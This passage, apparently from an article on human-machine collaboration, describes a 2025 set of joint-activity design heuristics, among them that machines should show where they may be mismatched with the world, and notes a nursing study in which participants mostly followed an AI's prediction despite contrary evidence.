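The joint-activity researchers are trying to fill that gap with rules of thumb, which *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) describes. According to Ohio State University, the first rule on their preliminary list is that a machine should convey where it is mismatched with the world, even when it cannot detect the mismatch itself. A search drone could show the date of its map beside the live picture, so that the operator notices when a bridge on the map is gone. This rule is more specific than "be a good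 teammate", but it is also hard to satisfy. In the nursing study, the notes put contrary evidence beside the AI's prediction, yet participants followed the red bar most of the time.
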